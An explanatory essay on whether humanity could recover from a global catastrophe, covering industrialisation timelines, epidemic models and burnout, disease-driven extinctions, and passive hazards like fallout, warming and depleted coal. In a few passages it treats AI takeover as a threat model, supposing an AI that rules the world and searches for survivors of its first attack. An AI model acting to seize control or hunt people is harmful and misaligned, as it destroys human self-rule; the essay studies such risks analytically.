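We can infer very little from a single case about how often industrialisation should happen, so Rodriguez assumes that its chance is the same every year, as in the simplest model of recovery from a takeover. Her central guess is that industry would appear an average of 10,000 years after farming, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years. If Britain was so lucky that industry would appear as early in only one in ten reruns of history, the average rises to 90,000 years.

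But people rebuilding after a collapse would have advantages that the first farmers lacked. Rodriguez estimates how much each would speed things up and multiplies the estimates together:

| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover machines and materials, minus depleted resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
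| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

The result is a recovery 3 to 90 times as fast as the original process. It would take 100 to 3,700 years on her central guess and 1,000 to 33,000 on her pessimistic one. Most of the gain comes from institutions and values, and she calls that estimate very speculative. Without their contribution, recovery would run at between about half and nine times the original speed, so it might be slower than the first industrialisation. A hostile ruler could suppress the institutions that the faster estimate relies on.

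Rodriguez compares the recovery time with the natural risk of extinction to estimate whether people would rebuild before a natural disaster wiped them out. If that risk is 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, the chance of recovery is between 97% and 99.99%. If it is 1 in 14,000 a year, based on *Homo sapiens* alone, the chance could be as low as 32% in the pessimistic case. She has since become more worried about stagnation, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

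Jehn instead adds up three stages: about 2,000 years from hunting and gathering to established farming, 2,500 to a complex pre-industrial society and 500 to modern industry. The total is roughly 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, but only under favourable conditions. He expects people to get back to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years and is quite uncertain whether they would get further. David Manheim is more optimistic. In a 2020 forum discussion, *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, he argues that past inventors mainly lacked the awareness that progress was possible. People recovering from a collapse would already have that awareness unless almost all knowledge were destroyed.

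### When there are no neighbours

No known collapse has killed more than 20% of the world's population. Every society that recovered did so while most people in the world were unharmed, and help from outsiders makes a large difference. Jehn points out that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, using technology that other countries had already developed. Without such countries to learn from, he thinks the typical 500 years is a better guide. A worldwide catastrophe, such as a complete AI takeover, would remove this kind of help.

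The historical record also has survivorship bias, because we can study only what left evidence. A village that died out in its second winter may leave almost no trace, while a city that rebuilt may still have its archives. The bias is worse for extinction, because observers exist only where humanity survived. If a thousand inhabited worlds each went through ten global disasters, and every disaster had an even chance of killing everybody, about one world would survive all ten. Its historians would find an unbroken record of recovery. Our own survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and the same doubt applies to the figure of 1 in 870,000.

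This bias does not affect every kind of failure. If a region empties, people elsewhere can record it, as they did with Norse Greenland. People living under a worldwide and lasting loss of self-rule could also notice it. The absence of any such case in history is evidence about human and natural threats, but those threats did not include an AI capable of ruling the world.

Modern societies may also be easier to break than the ones that recovered. A medieval village grew most of its own food, whereas a microchip may depend on several specialised factories, and a failure at any one can halt production. Sharing reserves creates a similar weakness. Rodriguez describes an experiment by Elga in which participants ran imaginary power companies that each supplied ten cities. Some could move spare power between cities, which was efficient in normal times. But in computer simulations, their systems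 were 35 times more likely to fail in all ten cities at once.

Rodriguez still expects that four billion survivors would keep critical systems running in at least some places. A commenter on her analysis adds that if half the population died, the need for food would also halve, so the survivors could get by farming only the best half of the land. That argument is persuasive for a pandemic that leaves machines and fields intact, but much weaker if the catastrophe also destroys the infrastructure or if somebody else controls it.

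Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on collapse, recovery and existential risk in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks extinction after a collapse and collapse without recovery are both unlikely but possible. In a comment on the script from A Happier World, he says the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. They might be much worse for humanity's future progress than today's dominant systems.

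## Why do pandemics burn out, and when do they not?

Europe's population could not have recovered from the Black Death if the plague had kept killing people as fast as it did in its first years. Most epidemics subside even without a cure, because the pathogen runs short of people to infect. It may then disappear or stay permanently. A few animal species, however, seem to have died out while a disease was still spreading among them.

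### How an epidemic uses up its hosts

William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the standard model of an epidemic in 1927 and, as *Epidemic models in measure spaces* (2021) notes, immediately applied it to an outbreak of plague on the island of Bombay. The model divides the population into three groups. S is the proportion of people who are susceptible, I is the proportion who are infected, and R is the proportion "removed", because they have either recovered with immunity or died. *Steady-state analysis of networked epidemic models* (2023) gives the equations:

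dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The infection rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible. Multiplying β by S accounts for people who are already sick, immune or dead. The removal rate γ is the rate at which infected people recover or die, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average.

The *basic reproduction number*, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects in an otherwise susceptible population. In this model it equals β/γ. If a patient infects 0.3 people a day for ten days, R0 is 3. The R in R0 is unrelated to the R that stands for removed people.

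Infections rise only while βS is greater than γ, that is, while S is greater than 1/R0. With R0 = 3, each patient infects fewer than one other person on average once less than a third of the population is susceptible. The *herd immunity threshold* is the proportion of people who must no longer be susceptible before infections start to fall. It equals 1 − 1/R0, or about 67% in this case.

The epidemic doesn't stop at the threshold. With R0 = 3, about 30% of the population is infected at that moment, and these people go on infecting others even as their number falls. To find the eventual total, divide the first equation by the third. This gives dS/dR = −R0 × S, and therefore S = exp(−R0 × R) if nearly everyone was susceptible at the start. When the epidemic is over, nobody is infected, so everyone is either removed or still susceptible. If z is the proportion of people who ever caught the disease,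 then

z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

This is the *final-size equation*. It is easy to solve by guessing a value for z and repeatedly putting the result back into the right-hand side. For R0 = 3, a guess of 90% gives 93%, then 94%, where it settles.

| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Proportion who catch the disease | Deaths if half of those infected die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
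| 3 | 67% | 94% | 47% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% | 50% |

In this simplest model, a disease with R0 = 3 that killed half of the people it infected would kill about 47% of the population, which is near the top of the range of estimates for the Black Death in Europe. About 6% would never catch it. The model assumes that people mix at random and behave normally throughout. People who stay at home reduce β, so a real epidemic would usually infect fewer people.

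### Does the pathogen disappear afterwards?

Many introductions of a disease never become epidemics. If one infected person arrives, the chance that the infection dies out before it takes off is 1/R0. This is a standard result, which *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence* confirmed in simulations of wild mammals. With R0 = 3, one infected traveller has a 1 in 3 chance of not starting an epidemic. If three arrive separately, the chance that none of them starts one falls to 1 in 27.

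A pathogen that causes a large epidemic can still die out once the epidemic has passed. Few susceptible people remain, so infections fall to a handful, and the last patients may happen to recover or die without infecting anyone. Epidemiologists call this *burnout*. The pathogen survives only if it keeps spreading until enough new susceptible people have appeared. If immunity is permanent and nobody arrives from elsewhere, births are the only source of new susceptible people.

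*Moderate deviations and extinction of an epidemic* (2019) sets out a version of the model with births and deaths. If μ is the rate of both, so that the population stays the same size, then

dS/dt = μ − μS − βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI − μI

R0 is now β/(γ + μ). If the pathogen persists, the disease becomes *endemic*, meaning that it is always present, and the infected share of the population settles at

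I* = [μ/(γ + μ)] × (1 − 1/R0)

Suppose that people live 70 years on average, the infection lasts two weeks, and R0 is 3. About one person in 2,700 would then be infected at any time.

Such a disease is very unlikely to last that long. The first epidemic leaves about 6% of people susceptible, and infections cannot increase again until births raise that figure to 33%, which takes about 24 years at these birth rates. To survive until then, the disease would need an unbroken chain of more than 600 two-week infections, even though each patient would infect fewer than one other person on average.

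Parsons, Bolker and colleagues (2024) derived formulas for the chance of burnout in *The probability of epidemic burnout in the stochastic SIR model* and checked them against simulations that follow every individual. They found that burnout is almost certain for typical short infections that leave people immune, in human populations of realistic size, if everyone mixes with everyone else. A longer infectious period always makes burnout less likely.

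The effect of R0 is less simple. For the shortest infections, the chance of persistence is lowest when R0 is about 2.57, and that value falls towards 2 as infections get longer. The same calculation helps explain this. A less contagious disease leaves more people susceptible after its first wave, so infections decline more slowly. With a very contagious disease, fewer births are needed before infections can increase again. If R0 is 10, they can increase once 10% of people are susceptible, which takes about seven years instead of 24.

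Many familiar diseases have nevertheless persisted for a long time, and Parsons and colleagues conclude that births alone cannot explain this. One additional explanation is that immunity wears off. If it lasted only two years on average, the susceptible share in the example would climb from 6% to 33% in about eight months through the loss of immunity alone. *The probability that an emerging infectious disease will burn out* (2024), a conference poster by the same group, extends the analysis to this case. Its results imply that SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, was almost certain to persist once it had taken off.

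Real populations are also spread across many places, so a disease can burn out in one while it spreads in another. *Infection Spreading and Stochastic Extinction* (2026) reports simulations of two adjoining regions. People in the first become immune after an infection, while people in the second can catch the disease again as soon as they recover. A wave that died out in the first region could leave a lasting infection in the second, and this was more likely when the regions were larger. A larger population also helps a disease persist within a single city. The statistician M. S. Bartlett introduced the idea of a *critical community size*, the population at which a disease has even odds of persisting for a set time. Below that size, the disease usually dies out and can return only from outside.

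A disease that becomes endemic is much less destructive each year than its first wave, but it could still delay recovery. In the example with R0 = 3 and lasting immunity, about 1% of the population would catch it each year. If half of them died, the disease would kill roughly 0.5% of the population a year, which is more than Europe's average growth rate during its recovery from the Black Death.

### Can a disease kill its last host?

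A deadly disease thins out the population it spreads through. Whether this saves the survivors depends on how the number of others each animal meets changes as the population thins. *Experimental investigation of alternative transmission functions* describes the two usual assumptions. Under *density-dependent* transmission, an animal in a population half as dense meets half as many others. Under *frequency-dependent* transmission, it meets the same number however few are left. Ecologists often use the second assumption for diseases that spread through sex or insect bites, since animals still look for mates when mates are scarce.

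The difference is greatest for a disease that kills everyone it infects. The Kermack–McKendrick equations assume density-dependent transmission, so with R0 = 3 such a disease would infect only 94% of the population. The remaining 6% would survive because infected people would die before passing the disease to them.

To make transmission frequency-dependent, we divide βSI by N, the proportion of the original population still alive. The same steps as before then give S = N^R0. At the end nobody is infected, so everyone alive is susceptible and S = N. With R0 = 3, this requires N = N³. Apart from N = 1, before the epidemic begins, the only possible solution is N = 0, so no threshold stops the disease before it kills every host.

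If even a few people survive infection and become immune, one wave of a disease cannot kill everyone. A disease that kills 99% of the people it infects leaves at least 1% of the population alive, or about 80 million people. That is far more than the number of survivors at which Rodriguez thinks extinction would be likely.

Boldin and Kisdi (2016) call it well known that a disease can drive its hosts extinct under frequency-dependent transmission. Density-dependent models usually do not predict extinction, but they can if the population has an Allee effect, meaning that individuals do worse when there are fewer of them, perhaps because they cannot find mates.

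Somebody in a small town may have as many close contacts as somebody in a large city. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* examines blood-test data for a range of diseases that spread directly between people, and finds the data roughly consistent with an R0 that stays the same across populations of different sizes. We therefore cannot count on a moderate fall in population to stop an epidemic. But this evidence comes from functioning societies, and contact would surely decline if the population fell far enough. In small, scattered bands like those Rodriguez considered, a sick person might have to travel a long way to infect anyone outside the band.

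De Castro and Bolker (2005), in *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction*, compared the theory with studies of real animals. In the simplest models, the pathogen infects a single species, spreads in proportion to the host's density, and always dies out before the host does. Field studies most often attribute the exceptions to a population that was already small before the epidemic, or to a *reservoir*, which is another species or a part of the environment where the pathogen can persist. In a tiny population, bad luck may kill the last animals. A reservoir keeps producing infections no matter how few vulnerable hosts remain.

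The native rats of Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean are a likely case of both. Black rats reached the island in 1899, and its two native rat species had apparently disappeared within about ten years. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) describes how researchers tested museum specimens for a parasite common in black rats. They found its genetic sequences in native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but not in earlier ones. People on the island had also reported many sick native rats at the time. The evidence is strong but circumstantial, because nobody can now test whether the parasite would have killed the native rats.

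One analysis that McCallum and colleagues cite could attribute only 31 of 833 animal and plant extinctions to infectious disease. They suspect the true figure is higher, because extinct species leave little evidence of what infected them and several causes often act together.

*To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a paper on a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils, reported no known case of a pathogen wiping out a species when it infected only that species. When disease did cause an extinction, the pathogen nearly always had a reservoir outside the species that died out. The devils were still a concern because the tumour spreads through bites, and devils bite one another mostly when mating, so transmission might not fall as the animals became rare. McCallum and colleagues report that devil populations have since evolved rapidly in genes related to resistance, but they still describe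 the species as threatened.

Humans are numerous and live all over the world, so an infection that passed only between people would be unlikely to kill everyone by itself. Extinction would be more likely if the disease also had a reservoir in animals or the environment, because survivors could catch it without meeting one another.

### Do pathogens become milder?

A pathogen that kills its host quickly loses the chance to spread further, so it may seem that evolution should make diseases mild. Since the early 1980s, following work by Roy Anderson and Robert May, biologists have usually thought in terms of a trade-off between killing and spreading. If the disease kills at a rate α, the reproduction number becomes

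R0 = β/(γ + μ + α)

A higher α ends infections sooner, which reduces R0. But whatever makes a strain more lethal may also make it more infectious. For example, a strain that multiplies faster in the body may have both a higher β and a higher α.

Suppose one strain infects 0.6 new hosts a day and kills its host after five days, for a total of 3 new infections. An intermediate strain infects 0.4 a day for 12 days, for a total of 4.8. A very mild strain infects 0.1 a day until the immune system clears it after 15 days, for a total of 1.5. The intermediate strain spreads best, even if it eventually kills most of its hosts.

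Australia provided a real-world test in 1950, when the authorities released the myxoma virus to control European rabbits. In its natural host, a South American rabbit called the tapeti, the virus causes little more than a harmless lump on the skin. In European rabbits, the original strain killed an estimated 99.8% of those infected. It spread throughout the rabbits' range in Australia within five years, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. Over the following decades, the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected virus from the wild and tested it on laboratory rabbits. These were a more constant standard than wild rabbits, which were evolving resistance that could have lowered the death rate even if the virus had not changed.

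Within two years, slightly milder strains that still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits had become dominant, even though people kept releasing the more lethal one. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that the strains that dominated later killed 60–95%. Mosquitoes carry the virus from sores on the skin, so a rabbit that lived longer gave them more time to pick it up. But very mild strains also did badly, because the rabbits' immune systems could control them, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*. After people released a different strain in France and it spread across Europe, milder viruses and more resistant rabbits again became common.

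The decline in lethality did not continue. Virus samples from the 1990s caused immune collapse in laboratory rabbits, and some killed them faster than the original strain had. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* interprets this as an adaptation to the growing resistance of wild rabbits. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* also concludes that resistance likely selected for greater virulence. Although the new strains would not necessarily have killed as many wild rabbits, which had adapted over decades, they would have been extremely dangerous to a population that had never encountered the virus.

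Pathogens need not become mild. Natural selection favours strains that spread well, and a host's death does little to reduce spread if the host has usually passed on the infection by then. Selection also does not act on future consequences, so it does not prevent a successful strain from destroying the host population it depends on. Biologists call it "evolutionary suicide" when natural selection within a population drives that population to extinction.

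A pathogen's lethality can also change suddenly without any evolution. Saiga antelopes in central Asia commonly carry a bacterium that does them no noticeable harm, but McCallum and colleagues report that it has killed up to 60% of the species in unusually hot and humid conditions.

Selection also acts on the hosts. *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* modelled populations that had to adapt to survive, and found that they were more likely to do so under an infectious disease than under a physical stress that permanently affected every individual. A disease leaves some animals uninfected for a time, and they can keep breeding while resistance spreads.

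### The frog fungus that stayed

Chytridiomycosis, a skin infection of frogs and other amphibians, is the worst known wildlife disease. One species of chytrid fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, causes nearly all the damage. It probably originated in Asia and reached other continents largely through human trade. *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, 2019) linked the disease to declines in at least 501 species, or 6.5% of all known amphibian species. Of these, 90 were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers.

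Researchers dispute the evidence behind these totals. Most of the declines began before anyone discovered the fungus in 1998, so the team often had to infer the cause in retrospect. Lambert and Womack (2020), in *Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”*, tried to reproduce the team's ratings of the evidence from its published data. More than half of the ratings changed, and many species went from having several lines of evidence to only expert opinion. Scheele, Garner and colleagues (2020), in *Response to Comment*, called this reassessment narrow and stood by the figure of 501. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but the fungus can clearly devastate a species. On the Caribbean island of Dominica, researchers were already tracking a large frog called the mountain chicken when the disease arrived. *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven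 species decline to near extinction* reports that the frog lost more than 85% of its population in under 18 months.

Under density-dependent transmission, the fungus should have disappeared as the frogs became scarce. *Amphibian infection tolerance to chytridiomycosis* gives three reasons why it did not. The fungus can survive in water without a host for weeks to months, tadpoles and some other hosts can carry it for a long time without becoming ill, and it infects a great many species. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports at least one positive test in 1,375 of the 2,525 species sampled.

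Some of these species tolerate the infection well. The best-studied carriers are the African clawed frog and the American bullfrog, both of which people have moved around the world. Even the last frog of a vulnerable species in a valley can catch the fungus from a healthy frog of another species. As long as such carriers remain, the fungus can kill vulnerable frogs without running out of hosts, so it faces little evolutionary pressure to become less deadly. Scheele and colleagues list its continued deadliness among the reasons it has caused such large declines.

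The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome in bats can also survive without its hosts in the caves where they hibernate, so it does not depend on large colonies. Since 2006 it has wiped out local or regional populations of several North American species, although European bats appear to have lived alongside it for millennia.

Declines from chytridiomycosis peaked in the 1980s, yet few species have recovered. Of the 292 surviving species with known trends, 60 (about 20%) showed early signs of recovery. Those 60 are only 12% of the 501 species that declined, while 39% were still declining. Most of the recoveries were small increases in particular populations. Scheele and colleagues put the chance of recovery at less than one in ten for a species that had lost more than 90% of its numbers and was average in other respects.

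Humans differ from the worst-affected amphibians in ways that should help. Species with large ranges declined less severely, possibly because part of their range was unsuitable for the fungus, and humans live in almost every climate. People can also work out how a disease spreads and avoid it. Conservationists have done this for mountain chicken frogs by setting up a captive population from Montserrat, where the species had almost vanished. This works as long as nobody carries the fungus in, because the fungus does not search for frogs it has missed. But an AI might search for people who survived its first attack.

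## Can a hazard without aims prevent recovery?

The chytrid fungus has no aims, yet few of the frog species it devastated have recovered. Unlike a fungus, contaminated soil, excess carbon dioxide and an empty coal mine don't grow or spread, but they can last for centuries or far longer. If one of them could permanently prevent survivors from recovering, a catastrophe could be unrecoverable without any adversary.

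### Radioactive land

Carlsmith uses nuclear contamination as an example of passive damage, and its decline follows a simple rule. The half-life of a radioactive isotope is the time in which half of its atoms decay. If the half-life is h, the share left after time t is

2^(−t/h)

Iodine-131 was a major danger in the first weeks after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. Its half-life is eight days, so less than a thousandth of it remained after three months. Caesium-137, which plants take up from the soil, has a half-life of 30 years. About 40% of it remains after four decades, and it will take 300 years to fall to a thousandth of the original amount. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so some ground near the reactor will stay contaminated for longer than farming has existed.

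But the affected area is small. The exclusion zone in Ukraine and the reserve across the border in Belarus together cover a little under 5,000 square kilometres. The world has a little over 400 power reactors, and if each ruined that much land, the total would be between 1% and 2% of the Earth's land surface. The zone is also not completely closed to people. Staff kept at least one of Chernobyl's other reactors running until 2000, and roughly a thousand people, mostly elderly, moved back to their villages without permission.

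Fallout from bombs can cover more ground, but it fades faster at first because most of its early radiation comes from short-lived isotopes. A civil-defence rule of thumb is that the dose rate falls to a tenth whenever the time since the explosion increases sevenfold. If the rate is 100 units after one hour, it is 10 after seven hours, 1 after two days and 0.1 after two weeks. The heaviest fallout lands downwind of explosions close to the ground, and most of the likely targets are in the Northern Hemisphere. Fallout could keep people out of some regions for decades and hinder population recovery there, but it is unlikely to prevent recovery worldwide.

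### How long would a warmer climate last?

Carbon dioxide has no single lifetime in the atmosphere because several processes remove it at different rates. *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide* (Archer, Eby and colleagues, 2009) compares it to nuclear waste, which has no single half-life because it contains many isotopes. The ocean absorbs most of the gas over several centuries, but this makes seawater more acidic and less able to absorb more, so a substantial share stays in the air. Reactions with calcium carbonate, mainly on the sea floor, remove part of that share over 3,000 to 7,000 years. The weathering of silicate rocks removes the rest over hundreds of thousands of years.

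*Implications of "peak oil" for atmospheric CO2 and climate* (2007) uses a formula for the faster part of this process. It divides the emitted carbon dioxide into five portions, four of which shrink exponentially at different speeds:

| Portion of the emission | Time for the portion to shrink to 37% of its original size |
|---|---|
| 26% | 3.4 years |
| 24% | 21 years |
| 18% | 70 years |
| 14% | 420 years |
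| 18% | Never shrinks |

Adding up what is left of each portion gives about 34% of the emission after 100 years and 19% after 1,000. The formula leaves out the slow reactions with rock, so its total never falls below 18% and it can't be used to estimate how much remains after 10,000 years.

Archer and colleagues compared nine models that do cover this longer period. They tested sudden releases of 1,000 and 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, the larger being about what burning all the world's fossil fuel would release. Once the ocean had absorbed what it could, about 20% of the smaller release and 35% of the larger one remained in the air. In a model that Archer published in 2005, 10–15% remained after 10,000 years and 7% after 100,000. In *Assessing the lifetime of anthropogenic CO2* (2025), Kaufhold, Willeit and colleagues found that silicate weathering removes the gas faster than earlier work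 had suggested. The geological record nevertheless supports a very slow recovery, which took about 150,000 years after a large release of carbon 55 million years ago.

The share that remains matters less than how much warming it causes. If each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3 °C, the 20% left from the smaller release would keep the Earth a little over 1 °C warmer than before industrialization, while the 35% left from the larger one would keep it about 6 °C warmer. Ten thousand years later, the larger release would still account for about 3 °C. Kaufhold, Willeit and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between climate and carbon cycle feedbacks could substantially enhance future warming*, also argue that intermediate emissions could cause significant warming over the next thousand years, because the climate's sensitivity remains very uncertain.

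Warming affects the whole planet, though unevenly, and it would hinder technological recovery mainly by making farming harder. Farming appeared only after the last glacial period, and Rodriguez reports that the leading explanation is that crops need a stable, temperate climate. If that is right, a climate without aims has already prevented technological civilisation for most of the time our species has existed. But that climate was cold and unstable, whereas the climate during the carbon tail would be warm and change slowly, and cooler regions might suit farmers quite well.

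### Crops and ecosystems that cannot return

Extinction is permanent, whereas radioactivity fades with time. Silphium, a plant that the Greeks and Romans prized as a seasoning and a medicine, apparently vanished about two thousand years ago, and people used other plants instead. Losing a staple would be far more serious, since wheat, rice and maize supply around half of the calories that people eat. But crop losses would block population recovery only if survivors lost several unrelated staples at once and found no substitute. Rodriguez thinks that even people who had stopped farming could look for traditional varieties in the many seed vaults around the world.

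Lost ecosystems can also be very slow to replace. After the worst mass extinctions, the diversity of life took millions of years to recover. A world with few fish or insects would feed fewer people, and less well, but the main cereals do not need insects for pollination. Some ecosystems return quickly if their species survive nearby. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, expects forest to grow back over abandoned farms in a decade or two.

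### Could people industrialise again without easy coal?

People have already taken much of the fuel and ore that was easiest to reach. Coal and oil take millions of years to form, so waiting would not help. Dartnell discussed this problem in an essay for the magazine *Aeon*. In a passage in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), he asks whether anyone without easily mined coal would have had the chance to try the first steam engines, which wasted most of their fuel. Going straight to the internal combustion engine would be difficult, because its parts must fit together precisely and engineers first learned their trade on simpler machines.

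Industry also needs intense heat. Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015) reproduces another part of the essay, in which Dartnell imagines a society that gets its electricity from wind and water and travels by electric train. It would still have to make iron, steel, brick, cement and glass. Giant mirrors can produce some heat by concentrating sunlight, but not easily as much as a blast furnace, so he concludes that people would have to burn something.

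Oil is a more serious loss than coal. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) notes that one standard set of figures assumed people had already used half of the readily extractable oil. They have burned a great deal more since. Coal is much more plentiful, with reserves larger than those of conventional oil and gas combined. Dartnell says in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that plenty of coal still lies near the surface, in places such as China and Russia.

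Rodriguez points out that in 2018 a single American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice as much as all of Great Britain produced in 1850. This is good evidence that the coal exists, but the mine uses enormous machines to remove the earth above it, and survivors with shovels would get much less. The coal is also a soft grade that cannot be turned into coke for blast furnaces, and people on another continent could hardly fetch it. A recovering society would need suitable coal that it could dig and transport, or a substitute.

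**Metal from the ruins.** Iron, unlike coal, is still there after people use it. Dartnell points out that even badly corroded metal is in effect a very rich ore. A thousand years after a collapse, people could smelt the frame of a fallen skyscraper with seventeenth-century methods. Scrap in good condition would be easier to reuse, since a smith only has to heat and shape it.

Some other materials would be harder to replace. Rodriguez says people have already extracted most of the sulfur in easily accessible volcanic deposits. Survivors would need sulfur to make sulfuric acid, which is used in fertilisers, batteries and explosives. They could get it from pyrite, but this takes more advanced chemistry. Phosphorus for fertiliser washes off fields and is difficult to recover. However, she thinks mineral deposits are large enough to last for centuries, and that crushed bones would do on a small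 scale. Modern electronics also contain tiny amounts of many metals, which are much harder to collect than steel beams, so survivors might have plenty of iron and copper long before they could make a computer.

Ironworkers used charcoal before they used coal, and Dartnell says that Brazil still makes a large share of its steel with it. It is less clear whether a whole economy could industrialise this way. The historian Warren Dean argued that São Paulo industrialised on wood and charcoal in the first half of the twentieth century, while most scholars had credited hydroelectricity. *Was Brazilian Industrialisation Fuelled by Wood?* (2005) finds Dean broadly right but says that he underestimated how much fossil fuel industry used, and it does not rule out the hydroelectric explanation. Brazil could also buy machinery and copy methods from countries that had industrialised with coal, so it is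 an imperfect model for a world without industry.

The supply of wood limits how far it can replace coal. Pacific Standard's *Peak Wood Forges an Industrial Revolution* describes how English ironmakers around 1700 had plenty of ore but too little wood that they could deliver at a profit. For a rough estimate, suppose that a hectare of managed woodland yields five tonnes of dry wood a year, enough for one tonne of charcoal, and that making a tonne of iron takes a tonne of charcoal. Britain made a little over two million tonnes of iron in 1850. Making it with charcoal would have taken more than 20,000 square kilometres of woodland, about the area of Wales. Britain also burned coal in homes, engines and kilns. If 1.5 tonnes of wood give as much heat as a tonne of coal, replacing all the coal would have taken about 150,000 square kilometres, or roughly two-thirds of Great Britain.

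So charcoal could plausibly supply a metal industry but not replace coal in every use. After a catastrophe that killed most people, land would be plentiful at first, because far fewer people would need food. Dartnell expects land to become scarce again as the population grows.

**Wind and water.** Much of the work that steam engines did requires motion rather than heat, and survivors could get that motion from wind and water. Dartnell imagines a windmill that looks medieval but drives an electric generator. It would require only copper wire, magnets and some knowledge that medieval millers lacked. Solar panels would come much later, because they need silicon about as pure as that in microchips, and purifying it takes an industry that already has plenty of energy.

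Rodriguez reports that researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. The average European uses about 40,000 a year, counting all forms of energy. A town of 10,000 people would need around 8,000 such windmills to live as Europeans do now, though far fewer to run its workshops. Water turbines can produce much more where there are suitable rivers.

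Depletion would probably make a second industrial revolution slower and more dependent on geography, rather than impossible. Rodriguez agrees that people could rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure that they could do so many times, because each attempt would use up more of the easily reached resources. William MacAskill argues that this is a reason to stop burning fossil fuels soon, so that some remain for people after a disaster. Stopping soon would also limit the carbon tail. If a civilisation burned nearly all of its coal before collapsing, its survivors would have less fuel and a hotter climate.

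### Why the barrier tends to weaken

Suppose the foreign troops on the imaginary island had sailed home after a year and left a thousand mines in the harbour. The islanders lose several boats before somebody starts a chart. Every mine they find and mark stays where it is. If they clear twenty a year, the harbour is safe after fifty years, and they can use parts of it much sooner. Now suppose a patrol boat returns every winter, and its captain studies the chart and lays twenty new mines in the channels the islanders have opened, so the harbour never gets any safer even though they work just as hard.

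The same reasoning applies to fallout, heat and scarcity. Farmers can measure which fields are contaminated and plant elsewhere, and plant breeders can select crops for a hotter climate. Neither hazard will adapt to counter their work. A hazard can therefore become less of an obstacle to recovery even if it does not weaken. An exhausted coal mine, for example, will stay empty, but people will need its coal less once they have learned to build generators.

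This makes the yearly chance of recovery more likely to rise than fall, but doesn't guarantee a rise. People can forget what they have learned, especially when a hazard keeps groups small and isolated. Some passive hazards also get worse before they ease. Ice sheets can keep melting, and seas rising, for thousands of years after emissions stop.

Outlasting a hazard also means surviving everything else in the meantime. Rodriguez considers two natural extinction risks. At the lower one, 1 in 870,000 a year, humans would have an 84% chance of surviving for 150,000 years. At the higher one, 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance would be about 0.002%. The higher risk is hard to believe, because it would have given *Homo sapiens* less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting the 200,000 years or more that it already has. But people who could only wait would be in a much weaker position than people who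 could adapt.

Passive hazards also differ in what they take away:

| Hazard | Duration | Area | Recovery it mainly hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb fallout | Mostly days to months, with some lasting decades | Mainly downwind of explosions | Population |
| Reactor contamination | Centuries, and longer near the reactor | Thousands of square kilometres per severe accident | Population |
| Carbon dioxide | Up to hundreds of thousands of years | Worldwide but uneven | Technology, through farming |
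| Extinct crops and ecosystems | Permanent, or millions of years | Wherever people relied on them | Population |
| Depleted fuels | Millions of years | Worldwide but uneven | Technology |

None of these directly prevents self-rule. A village with poor soil and no coal can still make its own decisions, as the families in the island's mountains do. Permanently losing industry might still be an existential catastrophe, the kind Ord calls unrecoverable collapse, but it would not put anyone else in charge.

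### When there is no refuge

People can study and avoid a hazard only if some of them live long enough to do it. If conditions stay lethal everywhere for longer than any shelter can support its occupants, everyone dies, even if the hazard doesn't respond to anything people do.

Radioactivity could in theory prevent recovery. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard warned that people could design hydrogen bombs to spread lasting radioactivity around the world. Writers on the subject usually discuss cobalt-60, which has a half-life of 5.3 years. If the initial dose were a thousand times what people could tolerate, they would have to stay sheltered for about 53 years. Extreme heating is another possibility, and Vermeer's team at RAND considered industrial gases as a way to cause it. In roughly a billion years, the brightening Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable.

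A passive hazard can therefore prevent recovery permanently in principle, so the claim that only an adversary can do so is false. But an adversary has a better chance of preventing recovery, because it can send limited forces wherever people are trying to recover, while a passive hazard has to be overwhelming everywhere. Suppose that survivors live in a hundred valleys. If a poison ruins 99 of them, people in the last one can eventually resettle the rest. But an occupier with enough police for only five valleys could control all one hundred, provided that people rarely revolted in more than five at once.

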